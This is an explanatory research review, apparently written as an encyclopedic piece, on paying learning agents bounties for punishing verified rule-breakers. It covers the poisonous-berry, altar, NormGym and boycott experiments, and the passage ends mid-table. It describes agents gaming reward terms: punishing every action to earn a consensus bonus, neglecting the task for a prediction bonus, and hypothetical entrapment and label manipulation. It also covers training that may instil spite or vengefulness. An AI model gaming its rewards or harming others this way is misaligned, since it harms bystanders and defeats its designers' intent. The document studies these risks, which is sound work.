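# Paying Learning Agents to Punish Only Verified Rule-Breakers

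## What it means to pay an agent for punishing only rule-breakers

A conditional reward for punishment is extra reward that a designer gives a learning agent for imposing a loss on another agent, but only if some check finds that the other agent broke a rule. The aim is for agents to punish rule-breaking reliably and leave everyone else alone. A similar arrangement existed in medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared what the rules were and private individuals enforced them if they chose to (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*).

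The *enforcer* is the agent that can punish, and the *target* is the agent it punishes or may punish. A *sanction* is an action by which the enforcer imposes a loss on the target for a supposed violation. The *violation label* is the verdict, from any source, of "violation" or "no violation" on which the enforcer's reward depends. A *bounty* is the reward the enforcer receives for each sanction on a target labeled "violation".

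### Learning from rewards, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The designer's intentions affect training only through this reward. The agent's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards, usually counting later rewards for less. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard model for one agent, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

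With several learners, the model becomes a Markov game, in which the agents' joint action moves the world to its next state and each agent receives its own reward. In the version that Köster and colleagues use, each agent sees only part of the state and learns only from its own experience. An enforcer therefore learns whom to punish while its targets learn what gets them punished. An agent has to learn to see and aim before it can punish anyone, and targets have no reason to comply until enforcers have become reliable.

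The agents' interests in such games overlap only partly, and without intervention the learners often settle on taking what they can for themselves. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models that start out cooperative also become opportunistic under standard reinforcement learning in multi-agent games, enough to exploit even advanced closed-source models.

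Reward shaping means changing an agent's rewards to steer what it learns. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic shaping for groups of agents, defines two forms. The designer either adds a term F to the original reward R, so that the agent learns from R + F, or replaces R with F. The aim is usually to speed up learning, which is slow when an agent is rewarded only at the end of a long task. But extra reward can also change what the agent ends up learning. A soccer-playing agent rewarded for each touch of the ball may learn to stand there touching it. Much of the theory therefore concerns terms that leave the best policy unchanged, especially potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this theory. A designer who adds a bounty for punishing wants to change the best policy, because without the bounty it is often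 not to punish.

### Why enforcement needs a motive

The public goods game, a standard model of collective effort, illustrates the free-rider problem. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with five agents for its analysis. Each agent holds one unit and may put it into a common pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five. An agent that contributes gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so it loses 0.4 by contributing, whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 2, and if nobody does, nobody gains anything. An agent that keeps its unit while the other four contribute gains 2.4, the most any agent can gain.

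Punishment can make contributing the better choice. If each of the other four agents takes an amount *d* from anyone who fails to contribute, a free-rider loses 4*d*, which outweighs the gain from free-riding once *d* exceeds 0.1.

But punishing takes effort and time, and it risks retaliation. Say a sanction takes 0.3 from the target and 0.3 from the enforcer. Four sanctions take 1.2 from the free-rider, and three take 0.9, still far more than the 0.4 it saved. Any one of the four enforcers can therefore sit out, keep its 0.3, and still benefit from the cooperation that the other three maintain. All four are in the same position. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (2017) explains that punishing non-cooperators is itself a collective act, so it has its own free-rider problem, known as the second-order one. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015)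 describes what happens in evolutionary models. Cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do and gradually displace them, until too few punishers remain to hold off the original free-riders.

Learning agents have the same problem. When Tang and colleagues gave standard independent learners a punishing action and nothing else, the learners mostly failed to use it well, and kept taking other agents' coins or leaving the snow for others to clear. Their own method does much better, but it uses a formula, not the learned policy, to set when and how hard to punish, so the agent can't free-ride on enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in public goods games, notes the same second-order dilemma in its game, where a punishment token takes one unit from the punisher and three from the target.

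Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, review the known remedies for agents' failure to punish offenders. A group can punish agents that fail to punish, but then someone must punish those that don't punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. It can tie reputation to enforcement, so that agents that punish offenders attract better partners. Someone can also pay agents to punish offenders.

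Tang and colleagues call the assumption that punishing earns the punisher a reward "clearly unrealistic". That may be fair for people or animals left to themselves, but it is a weaker objection when one designer trains all the agents, because the designer writes their rewards and can include any term that seems useful. The objection is stronger when the agents belong to different owners. Someone then has to fund the bounty for punishing, and it has to be worth something to an agent whose rewards somebody else has set.

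### Why the payment has to depend on a verdict

The simplest bounty pays an agent for every sanction. If the payment exceeds what the agent loses by punishing, it gains by punishing any target at any time, so a reward-maximising agent will learn to punish as often as it can.

Such a bounty harms bystanders and, less obviously, also destroys deterrence. Deterrence depends on how much more a target expects to lose by breaking a rule than by keeping it. If the chance of a sanction is 90% after a violation and 10% after compliance, breaking the rule raises the expected loss by 80% of the sanction. If the chance is 100% either way, breaking the rule adds nothing to the expected loss, so the sanction gives the target no reason to comply.

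Tang and colleagues tested several methods in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins and each hurts the other by taking coins of the other's colour. One comparison method gives agents a bonus for sanctions that match a group consensus. Both agents ended up punishing every action, earning the bonus but collecting no coins. The bonus was formally conditional, so the case shows how a condition can stop limiting when agents punish during training. However, the result comes from a paper promoting a rival method, and two agents are a very small group to have a consensus. Another comparison method, which gives a bonus for penalties that match the agent's predictions, did worse in three other games than plain learners with no such bonus. Its agents neglected the task to earn the bonus.

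A further worry is what this kind of training does to an agent's preferences. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe it in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. They define *spite* as a preference for frustrating what others want, held for its own sake, "at least under some conditions". Because of that qualification, an agent that values harming those it believes have broken a norm is spiteful, even if it never harms anyone else. They call this vengefulness, or retributivism, and distinguish it from punishing the same offenders for instrumental reasons such as deterrence.

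A conditional bounty, paid only when the punished agent has broken a rule, removes the reward for harming agents in general. But it still rewards what a vengeful agent would want, because the enforcer earns exactly when a rule-breaker suffers. An enforcer that punishes for the payment and one that has come to want offenders to suffer may behave identically throughout training and differ only later, for example when the payment stops or when punishing can no longer deter anybody.

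Macé and colleagues give several reasons to expect training to produce the second kind. When harming others directly is the best move, a desire to harm them is a good proxy for reward. A plain desire to punish may also be simpler to learn than a calculation of when punishing is useful. Training can also fail to correct excessive threats. If a threat is so severe that nobody ever provokes it, the agent never carries it out, so training never penalizes its severity. As a human precedent, they cite a review of research on revenge, which found that players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

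They want AI systems to keep some capacity for deterrence, and do not conclude that such systems should never punish. They leave open which punishment policies would preserve deterrence without reinforcing vengefulness, and admit that all of this is conjecture so far. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center has since investigated whether training on constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, generalises to spitefulness, but it had not yet published that work. The same review describes a better-established finding, that language models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can become malicious much more broadly. This makes the worry more credible, though correct enforcement is not obviously bad behaviour and may not generalise in the same way. In the meantime, experimenters can count wrongful sanctions, meaning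 sanctions on targets that broke no rule. A low count would show that the enforcer rarely punishes the innocent, but not whether it spares them because it has no wish to hurt them or because hurting them earns no reward.

### The reward term and its break-even point

The general form of a conditional bounty is short. On top of its ordinary reward, the enforcer receives:

| Enforcer's action | Violation label | Added reward |
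|---|---|---|
| Sanctions the target | Violation | +*g* |
| Sanctions the target | No violation | −*l* |
| Does not sanction | Either | 0 |

Here *g* is a net gain and *l* a net loss, so both include the reward *c* that the agent gives up to sanction. If the designer offers a bounty *b* and adds a fine *f* for punishing the wrong target, then *g* = *b* − *c* and *l* = *c* + *f*. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a term of this form, which rewards the agent for punishing when a trained model predicts the group's disapproval and penalizes it for punishing when the model does not.

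The enforcer is often unsure which row of the table it is in. Suppose it believes with probability *p* that the target is guilty, and that the label will be correct. A sanction then brings it *g* with probability *p* and costs it *l* with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected reward of

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

This is positive when *p*(*g* + *l*) > *l*, that is, when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, the probability of guilt above which the enforcer can expect to gain from sanctioning. The break-even figures below are my own calculations from published or invented payoffs.

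In the poisonous-berry experiments of Köster and colleagues, an enforcer gains *g* = 15 for punishing a rule-breaker and loses *l* = 20 for punishing an innocent agent, so the break-even probability is 20/35, or about 57%. An enforcer that is 50% sure loses 2.5 on average by punishing and should hold back. At 60% it gains 1 on average and should punish, although four in ten of its sanctions will then fall on the innocent. In one of Dasgupta and Musolesi's two schemes, the enforcer nets 2 for punishing a defector and loses 10 for punishing a cooperator, which raises the threshold to 10/12, or about 83%. In the other, even a correct sanction leaves the enforcer down 3, so the payment alone never justifies punishing, and the motive must come from reputation.

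The threshold is (*c* + *f*) / (*b* + *f*), where *c* is the cost of a sanction, *b* is the bounty and *f* is the fine. With no fine, it is the cost divided by the bounty. In the berry game a sanction costs 20 and the bounty is 35, which gives 4/7 again. A designer who raises the bounty to 100 to get more enforcement also lowers the threshold to 20%, which makes it profitable to punish agents that are probably innocent. Keeping the bounty at 35 and requiring 90% certainty would take a fine of 115 for each wrongful sanction. Köster and colleagues had no such fine. They describe the cost of a misdirected sanction as a "counterweight" to indiscriminate punishing, but it is a fairly weak deterrent at these payoffs.

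The formula leaves out the time that punishing takes and any other benefit of hurting the target. An enforcer can't earn while it chases an offender, and if it misses one berry worth 4 points, the threshold in the berry game rises from 57% to about 69%. Other benefits lower the threshold. Agents in the games of Vinitsky and colleagues can strike one another to compete for food, and Dasgupta and Musolesi note that agents which compete for partners may punish cooperators to make them look worse. Once such a benefit exceeds *l*, punishing increases the enforcer's reward even when it is certain that the target is innocent. A learning agent gradually comes to favour whatever has earned reward, without calculating *p* or comparing it with a threshold. The formula describes where that process should lead if training is long and varied enough.

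### The rule, the act and the label

The derivation assumed a correct label. In practice, the rule (what the designer wants agents to do or avoid), the act (what the target did) and the violation label (which determines the enforcer's reward) may not agree. In the berry game, the environment itself marks every agent that eats a forbidden berry, so the label always matches the act. The rule can still be a poor one, and Köster and colleagues deliberately forbid a harmless berry in one version. Vinitsky and colleagues instead get their label from a *violation classifier*, a trained model that learns only from what the group has punished before. If the group has been punishing useful work, the classifier will label useful work as a violation.

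They also give an everyday example of the difference between committing an act and being labeled as having committed it. Anyone who meets a child with chocolate all over its face can disapprove of the cookie theft without having seen it, but a sibling could have put the chocolate there.

Even honest labelling errors can lead to wrongful punishment. An enforcer that sees the label before it acts will punish any agent labelled a violator, including those labelled by mistake. An enforcer that acts first has to guess what the label will be. With the berry game's payoffs, if a faulty check labelled more than 4/7 of innocent targets as violators, this enforcer would gain on average by punishing an agent it knew was innocent, so the bounty would again be effectively unconditional.

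An enforcer can exploit a conditional bounty in three ways:

- *Entrapment* is causing a violation that would not otherwise have happened in order to be paid for sanctioning it.
- Manipulation of the label is getting the check to report a violation, by false evidence or by corrupting whatever supplies the verdict, when the target committed none.
- Punishment of doubtful cases is sanctioning every target whose probability of guilt lies above the break-even point, however many innocent ones that sweeps in.

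A higher break-even point helps directly against the last of these. It does little against entrapment, where the target really is guilty by the time the enforcer punishes it, or against an enforcer that controls the label and can therefore guarantee its own payment.

Besides *g* and *l*, designers have three other levers:

- A *compliance reward* is a payment to an agent for keeping a rule, which works on the target's motives and leaves the enforcer's alone.
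- A sanction cost is what the enforcer gives up for each sanction whether or not the target is guilty, and raising it from 20 to 25 in the berry game would move the break-even point from 57% to 71%.
- A *punishment budget* is a fixed limit on how much an enforcer may sanction in a given period, like the 20 tokens a round that agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* receive for rewarding and punishing one another, which cap the damage any one of them can do at 60.

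## A bounty on marked offenders: the poisonous-berry experiments

A bounty is easiest to study when the violation label is always right, because any punishment of innocent targets then results from the enforcers' behavior. The berry game meets this condition. A preprint introduced the game in 2020, and *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gave the final account in January 2022. The agents are small neural networks that learn from scratch, not language models, so the work matters today mostly as the origin of a design.

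### The game and its payoffs

Twelve agents train together, each with its own network, and a random eight of them play in each episode of 1,000 steps. They move around a small two-dimensional world, see only the area near them, and eat berries that come in 24 colours. The berries grow back quickly enough that agents don't have to compete for food. Besides moving and turning, an agent can fire a "punishing beam" at another agent nearby. The agents start out acting at random, with no concept of a rule or a punishment and no information about what the beam is for.

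Pink berries are poisonous. An agent that eats one gets the usual 4 points, but the poison takes effect 100 steps later, and every berry it eats from then on brings 1 point instead of 4. By then it has eaten many other berries and perhaps met several other agents, so it is unlikely to work out which berry poisoned it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. A sanction soon after the agent eats the berry helps, because it puts a large loss much closer to the act that caused it.

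An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that other agents can see but it cannot. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), an April 2021 draft of the same work, gives a practical reason for this: an agent that could see its own mark would solve the credit-assignment problem trivially. Because it can't, it finds out that it has broken a rule only when another agent hits it.

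In the payoffs below, the group totals for sanctions on marked agents come from the published paper, and those for unmarked agents were calculated by addition.

| Event | Agent that acts | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | – | +4 |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | – | +1 |
| Sanctions a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Sanctions an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

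The punisher gains 15 points because it receives a bounty of 35 and gives up 20 to punish. The target loses 35 points, so the bounty works like a fine that goes to the punisher. The group as a whole loses the 20 points the punisher gives up.

An agent gains 4 points by eating a harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if it is sanctioned. By this report's own calculation, eating the berry therefore loses points on average once the chance of a sanction exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. Even patchy enforcement should deter the agent, provided that it can learn what the sanction was for.

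### Three sets of rules

Each population trained under one of three conditions:

- With no rules, no berry is taboo, nobody ever bears a mark, and firing the beam always loses points.
- With the important rule, the poisonous berry is taboo.
- With the silly rule, the poisonous berry is taboo and so is one harmless berry.

"Silly rule" is the researchers' term for a norm that people enforce even though breaking it does no direct harm, such as a convention about headwear. The marks and payoffs are the same for both berries, so an enforcer can't tell from the mark whether an agent ate a poisonous berry or a harmless one, and has no incentive to distinguish between them.

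Köster and colleagues expected the group to earn more with the important rule than with no rules, and still more when the silly rule was added. The second prediction is surprising because the silly rule puts a healthy food off limits and gives agents more occasions to hurt one another.

### What the agents learned, and in what order

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall over training. Under both sets of rules it fell quickly, and after the early learning the group earned more reward than it did without rules, even counting the reward lost to punishment.

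The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. They learned this fastest where there were no rules, which makes sense because a shot never earned anything there. Where there was a bounty, random shots sometimes hit a marked agent and earned it. If 30% of the agents within range are marked, a random shot loses 9.5 points on average instead of 20 (this reference's own calculation), so the pressure to stop is only about half as strong. A bounty for correct sanctions can therefore make agents slower to stop wrongful ones, even when the marking is perfect.

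Next, sanctions on marked agents became much more frequent as agents learned to recognise a mark, chase the offender and aim. These sanctions later declined, and the number of taboo berries eaten fell at the same time, which suggests that agents were complying rather than that enforcers had lost interest. The share of time that agents spent marked fell throughout training, but this is weaker evidence of compliance. A sanction removes the mark, so the share would also fall if enforcers caught offenders sooner.

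Compliance came last, once enforcers had become reliable enough for their targets to learn from.

### Whether early punishment causes later compliance

If this account is right, populations that punish more early in training should suffer less poisoning later. Köster and colleagues compared punishment in the first fifth of training with poisoning in the second fifth, across 15 populations for each set of rules. With the important rule alone, the correlation was strong (−0.79, p = 0.0004). With the silly rule added, it was −0.39 (p = 0.15), too weak to distinguish from chance.

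The weaker correlation changed between versions. In the April 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues gave it as −0.5 with p = 0.057, just short of the usual threshold for significance, while the stronger correlation was the same in both. They suggested that the silly rule pushes early punishment so high in every population that little variation remains to correlate with anything. That's plausible, and the silly-rule populations did punish more early on and suffer less poisoning later, but the result it explains was unclear.

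Inferring cause from either number is also a problem, because some populations may just learn everything faster, including how to see, steer and aim. Such a population would both punish more early on and avoid poison sooner. The researchers acknowledge in the published paper that interactions among many agents could confound the result, so they added a second set of tests. They copied agents at 20 points during training and put each copy in a room with a single object, either a berry or a marked agent. They then measured how many steps passed before the copy ate the berry or shot the agent, up to a limit of 30. The copies did no learning in the room.

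These tests gave similar results. Populations that were quicker to shoot the marked agent early in training were slower to approach the poisonous berry later, with a correlation of −0.86 under the important rule (p < 0.0001) and −0.46 with the silly rule added (p = 0.085). The tests show that the agents had learned lasting responses to marks and berries, and were not merely reacting to a crowd. But a population of generally fast learners would also do well when tested in an empty room. Comparing the two sets of rules gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers themselves changed how much there was to punish.

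### The mid-training gain from a pointless rule

When the harmless berry was also taboo, agents at first ate more taboo berries, because there were twice as many kinds to eat. They also hit one another more often. But they came to avoid the poisonous berry sooner and more reliably than agents for whom it was the only taboo, and they ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total, even counting the harmless kind.

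To see whether this was a net benefit, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' earnings in each. The groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The differences in the fourth and fifth (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003) remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. The text of the 2021 draft gives identical test statistics but places the advantage one period earlier, so this report uses the published periods.

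Their explanation is that a second taboo gives enforcers more practice by producing more offenders. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever rule was broken, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each type of berry separately. Enforcers therefore improve faster, and agents that try the poisonous berries are punished sooner and more reliably. An earlier simulation had found a different benefit, in which silly rules helped individuals judge whether their society enforced rules at all.

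In the single-object tests, agents that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent. This supports the practice account but does not rule out other explanations. Agents with two taboos also received more punishment, and may have become more careful about berries generally. A condition with more poisonous berries but no silly rule would help to separate the effect of the number of offences from the effect of the number of rules.

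The gain was also temporary. In the 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues offered two possible reasons, the continuing burden of upholding a rule that does nothing useful and a tendency for agents to move more slowly while avoiding berries. They said these drawbacks weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. A designer might therefore drop the silly rule once enforcement works, or give enforcers practice in another way, such as through staged violations. The experiment tested neither option, as each population kept the same rules throughout.

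These experiments don't show that agents will develop enforcement unaided. Köster and colleagues point out that they supplied both the rules and a "hefty reward" for punishing violations. They also caution that twelve agents are too few to represent a human society.

### Why this bounty did not go wrong

The most important protection is a perfectly accurate mark that enforcers can see without having to investigate or guess. The break-even probability of 57% hardly matters when every clearly visible target is either certainly guilty or certainly innocent, so the remaining wrongful sanctions should come mostly from bad aim and poor perception. Agents also cannot mark one another.

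The second protection is the 20-point loss for hitting an unmarked agent. Without it, an enforcer who shot at an innocent agent would lose only time. Köster and colleagues write that this large loss is needed to keep punishment from being "overincentivized". They suggest that it could stand in for other people's disapproval of those who punish the innocent, which the game leaves out.

The mark also vanishes once somebody has punished the offender, so the first agent to hit the offender collects the bounty and any agent that fires afterwards loses 20 points. By this reference's own calculation, if the mark stayed, all seven other agents could fire at the same offender, earning 15 points each and taking 245 from it, over a single berry worth 4. The group would lose 140 points overall, and nothing would stop the agents from firing again.

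This creates a race between enforcers. One that fires a moment too late hits an agent that broke the rule but has already been punished, and the environment treats that shot as a sanction on an unmarked agent. Some of the punishment that the paper counts as misdirected may have happened this way. The paper also describes the mark as a simple change of colour rather than a tally, so a marked agent seems to risk no extra punishment by eating more taboo berries before another agent catches it.

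The size of the bounty matters too. If two agents took turns offending and punishing, they would gain 4 points from the berry and 15 from the sanction but lose 35, leaving the pair 16 points worse off each time. The scheme would become profitable if the bounty rose from 35 to more than 51.

### Paying to enforce rules that do no good

None of these protections ensures that the rule is a good one. An enforcer earns the same 15 points for punishing an agent that ate a harmless berry as for punishing one that ate poison. In this game, the pointless rule happened to help for a while through a side effect on learning. If the designer had mistakenly made the most nourishing berry taboo, the payments would have been the same, and there is no reason to think the agents would have enforced the rule less well.

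People do this without a bounty. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that contributing did harm. Each unit a player contributed returned only 0.8 units in total to the group of four, so everyone was best off if nobody contributed. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish each other and 3.4 when they could. Those who could punish earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment.

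In a second experiment, more than half of the participants rated contributing nothing as "very inappropriate", although it was the efficient choice. The players seem to have carried over a norm of sharing from situations in which sharing helps. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that some may instead have punished out of self-interest, to extort contributions, since each player gains a little from what others pay in. Either way, enforcement made the group poorer. A bounty adds to this danger because it gives agents a reason to enforce a rule even if they have no opinion about it.

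Researchers have since turned to language models, using arbitrary rules because a model can't have learned them from its training data. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model as a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café, with one of 50 hidden rules, such as which door to use or how to queue. Whenever anyone breaks the rule, a red cross visible to everyone appears on the offender. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and then has to complete tasks without breaking it. Seven models were tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best of them succeeded in 55.3% of test episodes.

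The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they struggled to learn from seeing others sanctioned. If that holds more widely, punishing one agent will do little to teach the rest, and a designer would need many more sanctions to spread a rule through a group. The berry agents also had to learn largely from their own punishment, but they had hundreds of millions of steps to do it.

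Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found a different weakness. In their experiments, a new model joined a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden writing rule, such as including a certain symbol. When the group also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer tended to copy these along with the rule. In one example it concluded that every response had to contain the made-up word "velmish". It kept copying such habits even when doing so carried an explicit penalty.

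Pointless behaviour could spread through a community of agents like these without any enforcement. Wynn and colleagues also point to earlier theoretical work implying that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. The newcomer could not punish anyone in either study, so neither tested whether practice on a silly rule would make language models better enforcers.

### A test for spite

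We can use the berry payoffs to calculate when an enforcer's conduct would reveal spite, though the paper does not do this calculation. Suppose an agent values its own points and also values each point the target loses, with weight *w*. An agent with *w* = 0 is indifferent to what happens to the target, while one with *w* = 1 values a point the target loses as much as a point it gains itself.

Hitting an innocent agent costs the enforcer 20 points and the target 35, so it is worth doing only if

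35*w* > 20,

which means a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. Hitting a guilty agent is worth 15 + 35*w*, which is positive at any weight from zero upwards.

| Weight on the target's loss | Value of hitting an innocent agent | Value of hitting a guilty agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | +15 |
| 0.3 | −9.5 | +25.5 |
| 0.6 | +1 | +36 |
| 1 | +15 | +50 |

All four agents punish the guilty, so while the bounty is in place, only an enforcer's behaviour towards innocent agents can show whether it is spiteful. The berry game suits this test unusually well because food is plentiful and an agent gains nothing by weakening its neighbours. In a competitive game, an agent might attack an innocent target out of self-interest rather than spite.

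Even here, the test misses some spiteful agents. An agent with a weight of 0.3 or 0.5 is spiteful by any ordinary standard, but it leaves innocent agents alone because it would lose too many points by hitting them. A larger fine for hitting innocent agents protects them better but also makes spite harder to detect. With the extra fine of 115 points that would raise the break-even probability to 90%, an agent would lose 135 points for hitting an innocent agent, and the test would detect only an agent that valued the target's loss at almost four times its own.

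A tester could instead reduce the number of points an agent loses per shot. At 1 point per shot, any weight above about 0.03 would make it worthwhile to hit an innocent agent. This would not work directly on agents like those in the berry game, which act on what earned reward during training. They would have to learn the new payoffs by experience, and that further training could itself change how they behave. The approach is more promising for language-model agents, because a tester can tell them the new payoffs.

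This test would miss vengefulness as Macé and colleagues define it, however many points were at stake, because a vengeful agent wants only offenders to suffer. To detect it, a tester would have to remove the bounty and see whether the agent still spent 20 points to hit marked targets. The agent would gain nothing from deterring offenders in the berry game, because the poison harms only those who eat it. Continued punishment would then suggest either vengefulness or habit, and telling them apart would take further work.

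The early fall in wrongful sanctions gives no sign of strong spite in the berry agents. This is unsurprising, because their reward depended on another agent's loss only through the bounty. However, the count combines any deliberate attacks with missed and late shots. The single-object tests could have separated them by showing how readily a trained agent fires at an unmarked neighbour when no other agent is present. Köster and colleagues ran those tests with six kinds of berry and a marked agent, but not with an unmarked one.

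## Published rules and trained detectors: the altar and boycott experiments

In Köster and colleagues' berry game, the environment marked every offender, so enforcers could punish correctly without knowing the rule. Enforcers usually have to find out what the rule forbids and then judge whether someone has done it. One group of researchers posted the rule in the game world for agents to read, and another used a detector to identify offenders from their behaviour.

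### A rule posted in the game world

*Altared Environments*, a 2024 workshop paper by Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, calls the posted rule an "altar", after the sacred places where early communities may have looked for their rules. The idea draws on a theory of law by Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper, and Barry Weingast. In that theory, a group can rely on ordinary members to punish wrongdoing if a commonly known source, such as a chief or a court, sorts all behaviour into "punishable" and "not punishable".

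Sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A ripe berry is worth 1 point, or 2 if it is the agent's favourite colour, which is red for half the agents and green for the other half. Planting earns nothing, so each agent has an incentive to eat what others have planted instead. Berries ripen faster when the most common colour makes up a larger share of them, so the agents do best if they all plant the same colour. The altar, a patch of nine tiles in the middle of the map, shows red. An agent that steps on it stores the image in a memory slot.

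Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted. After eating it may turn grey, and it then stays grey until it plants again. Any agent can "zap" another, which takes 10 points from the target. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With the altar, a zap costs the enforcer 10 points and earns a bounty of 20 if the target is any colour but red. The enforcer nets +10 for a correct sanction and −10 for an incorrect one.
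- With a hidden rule, the payments are the same but nothing in the world displays the rule.
- With free sanctioning, there is no altar, and zapping neither costs nor earns the enforcer anything.

The break-even probability with a bounty is 10/20, or 50%, slightly lower than in the berry game. A correct sanction also costs the pair nothing overall, since it moves 10 points from target to enforcer. Two agents that never planted could take turns zapping each other, lose nothing between them and save the time that planting takes. (These are this reference's own calculations.)

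Whether an agent turns grey depends partly on luck. Two agents may both plant red and then eat one berry each, yet only one turns grey and becomes a legitimate target for punishment. It stays grey until it plants, so several enforcers can each collect a reward for punishing it. The vanishing mark in the berry game prevented this.

With free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. Under the other two conditions, over 95% of the berries were red halfway through an episode. The altar agents earned more throughout training, and most of them eventually stopped free-riding or planting other colours, while several hidden-rule agents still did both. Wrongful sanctions fell in both groups. Correct sanctions rose in the altar group but died away in the hidden-rule group, even though that group still had free-riders to punish.

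It is less clear that reading the altar caused the difference. The altar always showed red, so an agent could earn the bounty by zapping anyone who wasn't red, without looking at the altar. The hidden-rule agents could have learned the same habit from the same payments. Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that the altar helps agents connect the rule with the payment. A good test would change the altar's colour between episodes, so that only agents that read it would know whom to punish. The researchers leave altars that change, conflict or are unreliable to future work. Their results come from a single game, and they report no statistical test.

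The earnings in *Altared Environments* also leave out what enforcers gain and lose by punishing, counting just the berries eaten and the points that targets lose. If the designer's 20-point bounty counts as an expense, each correct sanction uses up another 10 points that the comparison omits. The altar agents made more correct sanctions, so their advantage would shrink somewhat.

### Which rule-giver the group follows

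A posted rule is useful only if the group enforces it, and a newcomer may find several rule-givers making different demands. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with an agent built on the language model GPT-4. The agent joins a village of fruit-pickers and is told to "be a good citizen". At each step, one or more "Chieftains" announce which fruit everyone should pick. The villagers follow fixed scripts, and the only sanction is criticism.

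The researchers compared a plain GPT-4 agent with one with an added "normative module". Before acting, the second agent predicts whether the villagers would criticise an action and whether each Chieftain would. It then gives more weight to Chieftains whose verdicts match the villagers'.

When the villagers ignored the only Chieftain, the plain agent often kept obeying, even though they criticised it for this. The agent with the module almost entirely stopped obeying when there were five villagers, but not when there was one. Sarkar and colleagues consider that reasonable, since a single villager against a Chieftain is hardly a consensus. When several Chieftains competed and the villagers all followed the same one, the agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the plain agent often failed to settle on it.

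These results come from three trials per setting, with villagers who always agreed. The researchers told the agents that the community does better with a single crop, but didn't build this into the game. They also didn't model what anyone gains or loses by criticising, which they call a key limitation. The study therefore shows how an enforcer might find out which rule applies, but not whether a bounty would get it to enforce that rule. The module would also lead an agent to a harmful rule as readily as a good one if the villagers backed it.

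Trivedi and two of his co-authors also wrote a research agenda for AI and normative institutions, which Wynn and colleagues cite. Recent experiments give another reason to post rules where agents can read them. Li and colleagues report that the language models in NormGym, which struggled to learn from seeing others sanctioned, also failed to learn from others' compliance. Teaching a model to predict what it and others were allowed to do helped somewhat, but training did little to improve learning from others' behaviour. A readable rule might make up for this, but NormGym does not test that.

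### Making violators poorer

Even when a rule is clear, someone has to decide who has broken it. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019), a detector does this. The agents, like those in the berry game, are small networks trained from scratch. No authority can fine them, and they have no beam for punishing each other. The researchers assume that at least 80% of agents keep the rules and can "boycott" the rest by competing with them for resources.

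The detector takes a record of what an agent has done or collected and labels the agent compliant or a violator. Each compliant agent then learns from a changed reward:

*R′* = *R* − *B* × (average reward of all agents labelled violators)

Here *R* is the agent's ordinary reward and *B*, the "boycotting ratio", is a number the designer sets. With one violator and *B* = 1, a compliant agent receives the same reward for leaving the violator with one fewer apple as for gaining an apple itself.

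This differs from a bounty because the agent earns nothing for the act of punishing. The agent benefits whenever the violator has less, whoever caused the loss. *B* plays the same role as the weight *w* in the test for spite in the berry game. In effect, the designers have written vengefulness, as Macé and colleagues define it, into the reward.

Sun and colleagues tried this in two apple-collecting games, each with four compliant agents and one violator. In the quota game, nobody may take more than three apples at a time, and the violator takes up to five. In the greed game, the rule requires agents to have a reward that turns negative once they have collected more than two apples in the previous three steps. The violator's reward doesn't turn negative in this way, and the violator is also strong enough to collect in one step what takes the others two.

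| Apples per episode | Quota: each compliant agent | Quota: violator | Greed: each compliant agent | Greed: violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boycott (*B* = 0) | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | 795.5 | 1,110.0 |
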